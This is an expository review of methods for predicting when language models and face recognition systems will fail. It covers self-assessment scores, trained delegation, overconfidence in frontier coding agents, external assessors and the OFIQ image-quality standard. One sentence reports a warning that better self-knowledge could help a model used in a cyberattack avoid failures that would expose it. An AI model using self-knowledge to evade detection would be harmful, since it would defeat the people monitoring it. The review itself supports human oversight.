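*Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) introduced *internal confidence*, a method that requires no training. The prompt asks the model whether it can answer the question, yes or no. Without generating a reply, the method converts hidden states near the end of the prompt into probabilities of "Yes" as opposed to "No", then averages them, giving the most weight to the final token and final layer. In Yang and colleagues' version, probabilities from one layer before the last get 37% as much weight as those from the last layer, and probabilities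 from two layers before get less than 2%. Chen and colleagues found that internal confidence separated answerable from unanswerable questions better than a range of other methods on three sets of factual and mathematical questions. It was also much faster than methods that generate an answer.

A probe, the small classifier that Zhang and colleagues used to filter answers, can also work from the question alone, before the model generates any text. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.953 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.923 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.890 for Gemma-4-31B. Question length or the popularity of the subject alone predicted the outcome little better than chance. The test compared questions the model reliably answered correctly with questions it got wrong in all eight attempts. It left out the questions in between, which are the hardest to classify and which an operator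 would also have to handle. The AUROC fell as the models grew, but three models from two families are too few to establish a trend.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives a less favourable result for a probe, which it compared with predictions based on features of the prompt, including the category of question. Category was already a strong predictor, since the share of correct answers ranged from 62% in one category to about 20% in another. The probe improved prediction accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points overall, which was within the noise, and lowered it by 2.5 points on obscure questions. The paper points out that correctness depends on the world as well as on the model, so the network need not represent it anywhere. A probe may do well on a mixed set of questions mainly by recognising which kinds are hard.

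### Training the model to delegate

Yang and colleagues trained six open models, four from Qwen3 and two from OLMo2, to choose between solving a question and delegating it. They made the training labels from five attempts at each question, using the rules for success described earlier. The mathematics questions ranged from school exercises to problems from AIME, a US competition.

Training a model to judge its ability can change that ability. A model could learn to predict its old success rate perfectly but no longer achieve it. Yang and colleagues therefore retested each model after training, with five attempts at each test question, and compared its decisions with the new results.

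They compared reinforcement learning with three kinds of supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce given text. The text was the label alone, the label preceded by an explanation from the original model, or the label preceded by an explanation from a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own explanation and decision. It gains a point if the decision matches the label and loses one if it doesn't.

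The Qwen3 models initially had little to learn from in reinforcement learning, which compares 16 attempts at the same decision. They nearly always chose to solve the question, so all 16 attempts usually earned the same reward. Yang and colleagues therefore began training with the questions that the model chose to solve in some attempts but not in others. For Qwen3-4B, only 183 of the 2,260 training questions qualified. When Qwen3-8B was trained without this step, it chose to solve 484 of the 490 test questions itself.

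The main measure was *macro F1*, the average of the F1 scores for the two decisions. Each F1 score combines the share of those decisions that were right with the share of questions calling for that decision on which the model made it. This prevents a model from scoring well by always making the more common choice. Qwen3-4B could solve about three quarters of the mathematics questions, so always choosing to solve would have been right about 75% of the time but would have given a macro F1 of 0.43. The table gives the mathematics results.

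| Model | Macro F1 before training | Macro F1 after reinforcement learning | Ability kept after reinforcement learning | Ability kept after training on bare labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.53 | 0.80 | 99% | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.51 | 0.80 | 101% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.77 | 101% | 89% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.51 | 0.75 | 101% | 84% |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.74 | 0.89 | 102% | 2% |
| OLMo2-13B | 0.67 | 0.89 | 101% | 3% |

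Training on bare labels left the models with 34% of their mathematical ability on average, though two kept most of it and the other four lost nearly all of it. In science, the average was 20%. Training on explanations left the models with 83% to 91% of their ability on average. Reinforcement learning preserved almost all of it, and also gave the best or joint-best macro F1 in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and subject, the exception being Qwen3-14B in science.

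An operator could avoid the risk of harming the model's ability by training a probe on the model's hidden states instead of training the model itself. In a separate comparison on the two smallest Qwen3 models, such a probe reached a macro F1 of about 0.70 in mathematics and about 0.55 in science, compared with about 0.85 and about 0.67 for reinforcement learning.

### What the trained model misses

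Qwen3-4B, trained on a stronger model's explanations, was the model described earlier that matched its true success rate but chose wrongly in 21% of cases. When trained with reinforcement learning instead, it chose wrongly in 12%. Based on the published scores and counts, it kept 417 of the 490 questions, including 50 it could not solve, and delegated the other 73, including 10 it could have solved.

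Reviewing the 73 delegated questions would waste little time, since 86% of them needed help. But the model delegated only 63 of the 113 questions it could not solve, and the other 50 make up 12% of the questions it kept. That is above the 10% break-even point from the earlier costs, so the kept questions would also be worth reviewing on average. The true error rate among them is higher still, because a question counts as solvable if even one of five attempts is right. The model gives only a yes-or-no decision, so an operator who wanted to send more questions to review would have no threshold to adjust.

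Some of the model's success also came from recognising where a question was from. The test mixed easy school exercises with hard competition problems, so a model could do fairly well by delegating most of the competition problems. To measure this effect, Yang and colleagues shuffled the decisions among questions from the same source, which kept the number delegated from each source the same but broke the link between decisions and individual questions. Qwen3-4B's macro F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.70. Random decisions score about 0.5, so roughly two thirds of the model's advantage over chance came from distinguishing the sources. The benefit would probably be smaller for an operator whose questions all come from one source.

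### Having the model check its own answer

P(True) remains popular because it takes only one extra prompt. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) tested whether it is better than the probabilities the model has already computed. Five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions, then judged their own answers as true or false. Phalod compared this *self-verification* with two simpler scores. One is the total probability of the chosen option's text, and the other adjusts that probability for the text's length. Both are computed relative to the other options.

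On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, self-verification ranked Qwen-7B's answers much better than either simpler score. Its AUROC was 0.886, compared with 0.753 for total probability and 0.555 for the length-adjusted version. At a selective risk of 10%, the model could answer 46% of the questions using self-verification and 33% using total probability.

On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the order changed, with self-verification reaching 0.667 for Qwen-7B and total probability 0.742. For TinyLlama, the smallest model, self-verification scored 0.363, so the model was more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Changing the wording of the prompt lowered Qwen-1.5B's score from 0.620 to 0.548.

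A model that has learned a misconception may repeat it when asked to check its answer. Phalod offers a similar explanation but notes that the two tests differ in several other ways. Comparing self-verification with total probability is also complicated because total probability sometimes selects a different answer. For Phi-2 on ARC-Challenge, self-verification ranked answers better, but total probability had the lower area under the risk-coverage curve, probably because it selected the correct answer more often.

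Training can make the check more useful. Terven and colleagues used calibrated P(True) as their baseline filter, and their selector was a copy of the model trained to make the same true-or-false judgement. The selector did better than the baseline on trivia, which shows that an untrained P(True) can miss information available in the question and answer.

### Does a score need the answer?

Even a perfect score computed before the model answers can't predict errors that come from randomness in how the model writes its answer, though a score computed from the answer could in principle detect them.

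Yang and colleagues compared the two kinds of score on two models. The table gives macro F1, with each untrained method's threshold chosen on 500 separate questions. The third row uses the best untrained question-only method for each column, but an operator would not know in advance which method that is.

| Score | What it uses | Qwen3-4B, maths | Qwen3-4B, science | OLMo2-7B, maths | OLMo2-7B, science |
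|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trained by reinforcement learning | Question | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Internal confidence | Question | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Best untrained question-only score | Question | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | One answer | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Average token probability | One answer | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Self-consistency | Five answers | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
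| Semantic entropy | Five answers | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

Without training, sampling five answers did better than any question-only score in every column. After training, the pre-answer decision did slightly better than five samples in mathematics on Qwen3-4B and clearly better on OLMo2-7B. In science, sampling was still better by 0.06 to 0.11.

The definition of success probably explains part of this difference. In mathematics, a question counts as solvable even if the model gets it wrong four times out of five, so disagreement between its sampled answers is weak evidence that it can't solve the question. In science, the model must be right at least three times out of five, so most of its answers must agree. The comparison also favours the pre-answer decision, which was the only one trained on thousands of labelled questions. Yang and colleagues did not train a score that reads the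 answer, so their results don't show which kind would be better after equal training.

Once the model has answered, its hidden states add little to an error prediction based on the output. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added them to an error detector that already used information from the output, and AUROC rose by 0.002 to 0.060 across two models and two tasks. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that, in ordinary text generation, ten simple features of the visible answer performed at least as well as hidden-state probes.

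### Frontier models on longer tasks

Most of these experiments used small models and short answers. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three frontier models on 100 software tasks that could each take about 15 minutes and usually required changes to several files. Before the work began, a second copy of the model read the task and the existing code, without running anything, and estimated the chance of success. Another copy made an estimate after reading the finished changes, and one more did the same but was told to look for bugs first.

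| Model | Actual success rate | Average estimate after the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work | AUROC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models ranked the tasks by their chance of success slightly better before doing the work than after an ordinary review of it. With 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant, and some of the scores may be no better than chance. The results are still evidence against the idea that a model judges its work much better once it can read it. In one case, the model estimated a 45% chance of success before starting, because the task depended on exact names that it could not look up. A copy of the model then reviewed the solution, which looked plausible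 but failed, and raised the estimate to 82%.

Looking for bugs made the estimates less overconfident. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the estimates almost equally for successes and failures, so it did not help distinguish the two. Kaddour and colleagues calibrated this model's ordinary estimates much better by rescaling them to fit the outcomes. But rescaling does not change how the tasks are ranked, and a calibrated score with an AUROC of 0.58 is still a poor guide to which tasks to review.

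Estimates made during the work were not much better. Claude's confidence fell in 97% of its tasks, by similar amounts whether it went on to succeed or fail, so stopping the model whenever its confidence dropped would end nearly all of them. Barkan and colleagues ran a similar test with ten models on 499 software tasks. Only four models ranked the tasks significantly better after finishing than after their first step, and models with hidden reasoning did no better than the others.

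A score can therefore be useful without the answer, at least after training. For short answers, an operator who can draw several samples should usually do so, especially if the model has not been trained to judge itself. For long coding tasks, asking a model to read its finished work has so far added little, and an external check, such as running tests, is probably more informative.

### Cheap triage that depends on the model

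Asking a model whether it can do a task before it starts takes little compute. Qwen3-4B used an average of 0.39 seconds and 151 tokens to decide whether to attempt a mathematics question and explain its decision, while a full solution could take up to 4,096 tokens. Qwen3-4B answered 69% of the questions correctly on its own. When it passed 73 of the 490 questions to a much larger model, accuracy rose to 80%, compared with 72% when the same number were passed on at random. The same decision could instead send work to a person before the system spends time on it or takes an action that it can't undo.

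But the gate then relies on the judgement of the model it is meant to check. When the model misjudges its chance of success, it is usually overconfident, which is the more dangerous error. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiments, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70% or more, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks put it below 30%. The reviewer never sees failures that the model does not expect. Retraining may change both the model's ability and its estimates, so the operator has to test them again together.

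Using a model's stated estimate also assumes that the model acts on it. Barkan and colleagues found that stated confidence strongly predicted which contracts a model accepted, which supports the assumption in that setting. They also warn that better self-knowledge carries a risk. For example, a model used for a cyberattack could avoid the failed attempts that would expose it.

An operator can detect some of these problems by having people check a random sample of the tasks that the model chose to do itself. The results show how many failures get through. The operator can also use them to train a separate predictor, which does not have to rely on the model's assessment of its own ability.

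## Predicting failure from a record of past results

An *assessor* is a separate predictor that learns from a record of a deployed model's past successes and failures. It estimates the model's chance of success on a new input without querying the model. A model that is overconfident about one kind of question may keep giving high estimates of its own success however often it fails, but an assessor trained on the results can learn to give low estimates for those questions.

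An assessor needs only inputs and graded results, so an operator can build one for a commercial model whose internals are closed. Like other scores computed before the model answers, it also lets the operator reject a case without running the model. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to ignore the model's output. Training on human approval can make a model's wrong answers more convincing, but they can't mislead a predictor that doesn't read them.

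### From logged results to a chance of success

Suppose a company has 10,000 questions that a language model has already answered. The company has every answer marked right or wrong, then turns each question into numbers called *features*. These can be simple facts, such as length, or an embedding that represents the text's meaning. A standard classifier learns which features go with failure. A common choice is a *random forest*, which averages many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests on the features. The company checks the classifier's predictions on questions it left out of training.

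Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2022), in *Reject Before You Run*, built one of the first assessors for language models. The models' task was to reformat dates, names, email addresses and similar data after seeing up to ten worked examples. The team described each piece of text with 54 yes-or-no features, such as whether it contained an "@" or started with a digit. They trained a random forest of 100 trees on about 194,000 results from 22 Google models and four sizes of GPT-3.

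The forest predicted GPT-3's successes on new items with an AUROC of 0.916. GPT-3's token probabilities reached 0.929, but using them requires running GPT-3, while the forest needs only about 1,450 simple comparisons.

The researchers then rejected every item to which the assessor gave less than a 1% chance of success. This removed 5,340 items, of which 5,114 were failures (46% of all failures) and 226 were right answers (under 2% of all right answers). The filter would save a lot of computing, but 31% of GPT-3's answers to the remaining items were wrong, so those answers would still need review before they were safe to use.

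The same counts show that the assessor was miscalibrated. It gave GPT-3 less than a 1% chance of getting each rejected item right, but GPT-3 got about 4% of them right. The assessor also had an advantage that many operators would lack. GPT-3 does much better with more worked examples, and the assessor could infer the number of examples from the input. This would not help an operator who always supplies the same number.

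### Cases kept at a tolerated error rate

PredictaBoard is a benchmark that scores a model together with its assessor, which predicts, without using the model's output, whether the model will fail. Scoring the assessor alone would reward useless models, since a model that always fails is perfectly predictable. The main measure is coverage at a given selective risk, meaning the share of cases the pair can keep while the error rate among them stays below a chosen limit.

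Pacchiardi and colleagues illustrate the idea with two systems. System A answers 66% of questions correctly and system B only 50%, but B's failures are easier to predict. They measure predictability with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted chance of success and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower scores are better, and A's assessor scores 0.132 and B's scores 0.029.

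An example with 100 questions shows how B can be more useful. Suppose B's assessor assigns an 83% chance of success to each of the 50 questions B gets right and 17% to each of the 50 it gets wrong. Every squared difference is 0.17², so the Brier score is 0.029. Suppose A's assessor can only sort questions into a safer group of 66, of which A fails 8, and a riskier group of 34, of which A fails 26. If it assigns each question its group's true success rate, its Brier score is about 0.13. The last row uses the earlier costs of 50 for an error and 5 for a review, and assumes the reviewer is always right.

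| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 100 | 66 | 50 |
| Cases kept if 10% errors are tolerable | 0 | 50 |
| Cases kept if 20% errors are tolerable | 66 | 50 |
| Lowest total cost with review | 500 | 250 |

A's safer group has an error rate of 12%, so at a limit of 10% the operator can't accept any of A's answers without review. At these costs, reviewing all 100 is cheapest. With B, the operator reviews 50 cases and accepts the other 50 without an error. But B's advantage depends on the limit. At 20%, the operator can accept more answers from A than from B. If nobody can review anything, A is better because it makes 34 errors and B makes 50.

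Pacchiardi and colleagues first paired each of 41 language models with 12 simple assessors, making 492 pairs. Each assessor combined one of four ways of turning text into numbers with one of three kinds of classifier. The assessors learned from the models' results on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Most predicted failures little better than chance, and the best had an AUROC of about 0.7. The leading pairs kept a good share of cases at a 20% error limit but far fewer at 10%, and every pair kept close to none at limits below 5%. Different pairs led at different limits, so an operator has to choose the limit before choosing the pair.

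These shares come from observed error rates, without the allowance for luck in Geifman and El-Yaniv's method. An operator who needs a guarantee would therefore keep even fewer cases.

The pair that did best at the 20% limit was GPT-4o with a simple classifier as the assessor. The wrong answers that this assessor rated safest were mostly to short questions that seemed straightforward, and the right answers it rated riskiest were to very long questions, many of them about law. The assessor had apparently learned something close to how hard a question looks, and it missed the same failures that people miss.

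### Signs of trouble in how the model reads the input

More informative features might help predict some of these failures. In *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025) computed features from the probabilities a model assigns to the words of the question. They tested models on interpreting figurative language, such as deciding whether an idiom was meant literally. A model may misinterpret such a phrase and still answer with confidence.

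The basic measure is *surprisal*, −log₂ P, where P is the probability the model gave to a token before seeing it. A token with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3, and less likely tokens have higher values. Mi and colleagues added measures of how uncertain the model was about the next token and how much each token helped it predict the one after. A classifier learned to predict errors from the averages and peaks of these measures. A second version also used measurements around the idiom or metaphor, whose position the datasets marked.

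The study tested seven models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on five datasets and measured failure detection by F1 score, out of 100. On idioms, the best simple baseline for Llama-3.1-8B scored 22.8. The whole-sentence features raised this to 41.3, and the features measured around the idiom raised it to 50.0. For Qwen2.5-14B, the baselines detected no failures, while the whole-sentence features scored 5.7 and those measured around the idiom scored 27.6.

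The scores for small models are much higher, but some are weak evidence that the new whole-sentence features carry information. On one dataset, those features and every baseline scored 98.9 at predicting the failures of Llama-3.2-1B. A predictor that flags every input would get the same score if the model failed about 98% of the time. The improvements on larger models are better evidence, though the predictors still miss many of those models' failures.

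This method needs the model's token probabilities for the input, but not its answer. The operator of a closed model may not be able to get those probabilities. The better version also needs someone to mark the difficult phrase.

### One difficulty or many

*Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for testing people, gives each question a difficulty b and each test-taker an ability θ on the same scale. In the simplest version, the chance of a right answer is

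P = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

For a model with an ability of 1.5 and a question with a difficulty of 0.5, the chance of success is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. The chance of failure is 27%, so at the earlier costs the question should go to a reviewer. The chance of failure falls to 10% when ability exceeds difficulty by ln 9, about 2.2, so this model should answer only questions with a difficulty below −0.7. A fuller version adds a minimum chance of success from guessing. With four answer options, this minimum is 0.25, and the chance of success in the example rises to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.73, or 0.80.

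The theory works well for comparing test-takers, but less well for deciding which new questions to review. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) object in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* that the estimates depend on which models took the test, and so go out of date quickly. They add in the supplement that standard versions of the theory can't predict performance on a question that wasn't in the original estimation. The simplest formula also puts questions in the same order of risk for every model, so it can't represent a model that fails on questions most others get right.

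Zhou and colleagues replace the single difficulty with 18 *demand levels*. Eleven describe general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five describe areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. Written rubrics define the levels from 0 to 5 and above. They tie each level to the number of people one would need to ask for a 95% chance that at least one succeeds, about 1,000 at level 3. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people, averaging 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement.

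A model's results at each level then determine its ability on the same scale. One DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters has abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning. Typical questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, need levels of only 2, 1 and 0 in these, and the model gets 90.5% right. On hard olympiad problems, with demands of around 4 and sometimes 5, it gets 13.3%. It scores slightly lower on the graduate science test GPQA (59.1%) than on easier olympiad problems (61.8%). GPQA demands less reasoning than those problems but also requires a lot of scientific knowledge, and a single difficulty score would not show that this explains the lower result.

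In the preprint of the same work, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) trained assessors for 15 models on these demand levels and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess, and compared these assessors with ones that used the question's text. The table gives averages weighted toward the more accurate models. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

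| Information used by the assessor | AUROC | Calibration error (percentage points) | Training time per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 demand measures | 0.839 | 1.1 | 4 seconds on a laptop processor |
| Average word embedding | 0.805 | 3.2 | 160 seconds on a laptop processor |
| Full text, read by a fine-tuned language model | 0.840 | 4.3 | 300 hours on a graphics processor |

Predictions based on the demand measures ranked questions as well as the fine-tuned language model's did, and their probabilities were better calibrated, which matters when a threshold is set from costs. They also lost less accuracy on new tasks and benchmarks.

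An AUROC of 0.84 is much higher than the best result in PredictaBoard, but the two are not directly comparable because PredictaBoard's main test used one benchmark, while this one mixed 63 tasks of very different difficulty. An assessor can do well on such a mixture partly by recognising the harder tasks, as Yang and colleagues' models did when they delegated competition problems. The short training time also doesn't include the time needed to rate the questions. Before the assessor can score a new question, a language model has to judge all these demands, which could cost the operator more than having the deployed model answer the question.

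### The price of labels and the role of chance

Most of the effort usually goes into building the record. Someone has to decide whether each past answer was right, and a reliable model produces few failures to learn from. If a model fails on 2% of questions, 10,000 graded answers contain only about 200 failures.

Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (*100 instances is all you need*, 2024) reduced the testing needed to predict a new model's failures by reusing older models' results. They tested the new model on about 100 reference questions. A shared assessor, trained on the older models' results, then combined the new model's results with the features of any other question to predict whether the model would succeed on it. In one experiment, the older models were OpenAI systems up to GPT-3.5, and the new ones were four versions of GPT-4.

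On questions similar to those in the record, the shared assessor was only slightly worse than one built from the new model's results on the full training set of about 21,000 questions. The shared assessor saves less testing than this comparison suggests, because an assessor built from 3,000 of one model's results was nearly as good as one built from the full set. Choosing the 100 reference questions at random worked about as well as more elaborate methods. However, a model that is right 98% of the time would fail on only about two of 100 random questions, too few to show much about its weaknesses, so its operator should probably use harder reference questions.

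Better records can't remove all the uncertainty. Suppose a model fails 10% of the time on half of its questions and 40% of the time on the other half, with failures occurring at random within each half. An assessor that predicted these rates exactly would still have an AUROC of only 0.70, because many failures would occur in the safer half and many successes in the riskier one. An AUROC of 0.70 could therefore come from a poor assessor or from a model whose failures are mostly random. The operator can find out which by running the model several times on the same questions. If the results vary, the share of right answers is also a better training label than the result of a single run.

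Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo suggest that randomness in the models' answers may limit prediction on unfamiliar kinds of questions. But they ran the models at the least random setting, where answers vary only slightly, so randomness is unlikely to explain much of the weak prediction in their own results. Sensitivity to wording is another possible cause. If a small rewording changes an answer from right to wrong but barely changes the features the assessor uses, the assessor can't predict the failure, even when the model always gives the same answer to the same text.

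### The parallel with biometric utility

Programs that predict biometric utility closely resemble assessors, since they too learn from recorded outcomes, but their developers can get labels with less work. Once the developers know who is in each photograph, a matcher can compare millions of pairs without anyone grading the results. Each comparison also gives a similarity score, which distinguishes a narrow success from a clear one. A language model's answer is usually marked only right or wrong, and checking it may take an expert.

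Failures are easier to predict for language models than for biometric systems in one respect, because the question usually contains everything the model will receive. A biometric score describes only one of the two photographs being compared, and the failure may be due to the other.

### A predictor that the overseer controls

An operator or regulator can control the record, the assessor and the threshold. The model's supplier can't raise the scores by training the model to sound more confident. The supplier could raise them by training the model on the reference questions, so these should stay private, especially if there are only 100.

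The overseer can also check the assessor with simple counts, like those that revealed the calibration error in *Reject Before You Run*. An assessor based on demand levels can help explain individual decisions and, unlike one based on an embedding, help the operator choose a reviewer. If it flags a question with high demands for scientific knowledge, the operator can send the question to someone who has that knowledge.

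On current evidence, an assessor is more useful for choosing which cases to review first than for certifying that the rest are safe, so people should still check a random sample of the accepted cases. They can add the failures they find to the record.

The record should also include some of the cases the assessor rejects. If the model never runs on them, nobody learns which ones it would have got right, and the assessor can keep rejecting them after the model has improved. Where a trial run is safe, the operator can run the model on a random sample of these cases and compare its answers with the reviewers' decisions, without using the answers.

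## Whether a score must be built for one model

An assessor is trained on the failures of one deployed model, but a clerk who takes a passport photograph can't know which models will process it. Border agencies in many countries may compare it with live images for years, using matchers from different suppliers. For this reason, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre called in 2019 for a vendor-independent face quality metric. Terhörst, Kolf and colleagues (2020) argue in *SER-FIQ* that a score should instead describe the particular recognition model in use, because each model has its own biases and patterns of decision.

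The dispute is mainly about ranking, since no score can be calibrated for every system at once. A photograph with a score of 30 might have a 5% chance of failing with an old matcher and a 0.5% chance with a new one. Each operator can correct for this by measuring the failure rate at each score on its own system. But if the photographs that are hard for one matcher differ from those that are hard for another, no such correction will rank the photographs correctly for both. A common score therefore relies on the assumption behind the simplest formula of item response theory, that the same inputs are hardest for all systems.

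A score built for one model can partly predict another model's failures. Suppose two matchers each fail on 100 of 10,000 photographs, and 60 of those photographs are the same. If people reviewed the 100 photographs ranked worst by a perfect score for the first matcher, they would find 60 of the second matcher's failures. If they reviewed 100 photographs chosen at random, they would find one on average. They would still miss the other 40 failures, which a perfect score for the second matcher would identify. The six recognition algorithms in Adler and Dembinsky's mugshot study also agreed only partly about which photographs were good, though those algorithms date from 2006.

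### The standard and its reference tool

ISO/IEC 29794-5 (2025), *Information technology — Biometric sample quality — Part 5*, is the international standard for face image quality. It covers photographs used as references in identity documents, for enrolling people in a system, and live for immediate comparison. It applies to single images, and excludes comparisons between images and tests of how well quality algorithms perform. A program can therefore follow the standard exactly and still predict a particular matcher's failures poorly.

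*OFIQ* (Open Source Face Image Quality) is the reference implementation, a free program that computes the standard's measures. The German Federal Office for Information Security developed it, and eu-LISA, the agency that runs the European Union's large border databases, maintains it. *Face Image Sample Quality with OFIQ* (Busch, 2026) describes how it works. The program finds the face, locates 98 points on it, rotates the image so the eyes are level, and separates skin from hair, glasses, clothes and background. It then computes a *unified quality score* for the whole image and *component measures* for individual properties.

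*FaceOracle* (2025) explains that the standard divides the components into capture-related ones, such as uneven lighting, and subject-related ones, such as pose or an open mouth. OFIQ measures an open mouth by dividing the largest gap between the lips by the distance from the chin to the midpoint between the eyes. In an example from Yang's *NIST FATE Quality Specific Image Defect Detection (SIDD)* (2025), a value of 0.08 leads to the instruction "Close mouth".

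According to eu-LISA's question-and-answer page *OFIQ*, the standard's algorithms measure how closely a photograph follows the international rules for passport portraits. *Image Quality Assessment of Identity Cards* (2026) reports that OFIQ's developers also considered recognition results, and dropped two measures of how brightness is distributed because these measures did not improve face recognition.

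Biometric Update's *OFIQ community reviews early results of biometric quality assessment tool* describes OFIQ's unified score as a combination of 27 factors, but Busch, who chairs the OFIQ user group's meetings, attributes it to a single face recognition model, MagFace. A score intended for all face recognition systems therefore comes from one of them, and using OFIQ with any other tests whether the score transfers.

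According to Grother, the developers of the fingerprint program NFIQ 2 used similarity scores from nine commercial matchers to sort the training images into useful and poor ones. An image that was hard for only one matcher would therefore have had less influence on the training.

### Tests of OFIQ on other matchers

Biometric Update describes a test by eu-LISA and the Joint Research Centre on the matcher that eu-LISA uses. OFIQ predicted the matcher's accuracy significantly better than a quality program from the matcher's supplier did. This is good evidence that a general score can be useful for a system it was not built on. It is weaker evidence against tailored scores, because the supplier's program may not have been trained on the matcher's failures.

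OFIQ also did well in NIST's tests, and Busch calls it the best performer on NIST's error-versus-discard curves. In September 2025, however, Biometric Update's *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions* reported other programs at the top of NIST's quality rankings, so whether OFIQ ranks first may depend on the date and the settings. NIST's curves also combine the results of 15 matchers, which can hide a score's poor performance on any one of them.

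Sirotin, Tipton, Howard and Vemury reached a much less favourable conclusion in the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) paper *On the Utility of the Open Source Facial Image Quality Tool*, which tested OFIQ with 16 commercial face recognition systems. According to Biometric Update's *DHS study suggests OFIQ value ‘extremely limited’ for its biometrics use cases*, the systems were highly accurate at matching faces with very low OFIQ scores, and filtering out low-scoring images did not substantially reduce error rates. The article gives no error rates or sample sizes.

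The high accuracy on low-scoring faces could occur even with a good ranking. Suppose a matcher fails on 10 of the 500 lowest-scoring photographs and on 10 of the other 9,500. It matches 98% of the low-scoring group, but discarding that group still nearly halves the error rate, from 0.20% to 0.11%. The filtering result is stronger evidence against OFIQ. If a filter discards a meaningful share of images and the error rate hardly changes, most of the failures must be on images it keeps.

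Biometric Update's *Face biometrics image quality assessment tool maturing as eu-LISA plans integration* reports Busch's reply. He argued that the study's criteria, including the size of its dataset and its choice of face recognition systems from 15 vendors, make it less applicable to the user group's goals. Dataset size could matter a great deal. If a matcher failed on 0.2% of 1,000 photographs, there would be about two failures, too few to tell whether a filter worked. The objection to the choice of systems is weaker for an operator who uses one of them or a system of similar accuracy.

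The DHS researchers also found that taking another photograph sometimes did not significantly improve quality. Even a better photograph may not be worth the time if the matcher can already read the first one. If low-scoring photographs fail 2% of the time, retaking them would only break even at the costs given earlier, even if every second photograph were perfect.

The researchers suggested using OFIQ to choose the best of several images for matching. But Grother advises storing all of a person's reference images where possible, because a lower-quality image may still match a new photograph with a similar angle or expression.

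*Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* (Singal, 2026) reports that poor scores do not always predict matching failures in tests by NIST, DHS and UNHCR, the UN refugee agency. Singal attributes this to better face recognition. As matchers get better at handling blur or a turned head, a score that responds to those defects becomes less useful. A score tailored to a new matcher might predict the few remaining failures, or those failures might be too irregular for any score to predict. The DHS study doesn't show which is true, because it tested one general score and no tailored ones.

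### Using the deployed model to score the image

SER-FIQ uses the matcher itself to estimate image quality. It relies on *dropout*, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it does not depend too heavily on any one part. SER-FIQ keeps dropout on after training and passes the same photograph through the network 100 times, producing 100 slightly different embeddings. If they are close together, the embedding depends little on which parts are off, and the image gets a high score.

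With 100 embeddings, there are 4,950 pairs. If d is the average distance between the two embeddings in a pair, the score is

q = 2 / (1 + e^(0.99d))

Identical embeddings give a score of 1. An average distance of 0.2 between embeddings gives 0.90, and a distance of 1 gives 0.54. The method needs no quality labels or second photograph. To save time, Terhörst and colleagues repeated only the calculation between the last two layers.

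The SER-FIQ paper tested its method with two matchers, FaceNet and the more recent ArcFace, on two collections of photographs taken under uncontrolled conditions. In one version the deployed matcher scored the images, and in the other a small separate network scored them from the matcher's embeddings. For comparison, the paper also tested three general image metrics, FaceQnet, a commercial quality program, and the method of Best-Rowden and Jain.

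The version that used the deployed matcher outperformed all six competing methods by a large margin, especially at a strict false match rate of 0.1%. The version that used the separate network outperformed them in most tests. Terhörst and colleagues conclude that a quality score should be specific to the deployed model.

The comparison does not isolate the benefit of using the same model. The small network was trained on photographs of 1,199 people taken under controlled conditions, while the matchers were trained on a much larger collection. The small network may have produced worse scores simply because it was a worse network. It was also only partly separate from the deployed matcher, since it used that matcher's embeddings as input. A cleaner test would use ArcFace to score the photographs and FaceNet to match them, then swap the two.

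Results from the commercial program are more direct evidence that a score that helps one model may not help another. Discarding the photographs the program scored lowest generally improved FaceNet's results but not ArcFace's. Terhörst and colleagues suggest that ArcFace could already handle the defects the program had learned to detect. An operator who replaced FaceNet with ArcFace and kept the program would have kept discarding photographs without any benefit.

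A score tailored to one model can still predict that model's failures poorly, so a general score can be better. FaceQnet's developers trained it on labels from the same FaceNet embeddings that the test used, but its results with FaceNet were mediocre, possibly because it overfitted its training data.

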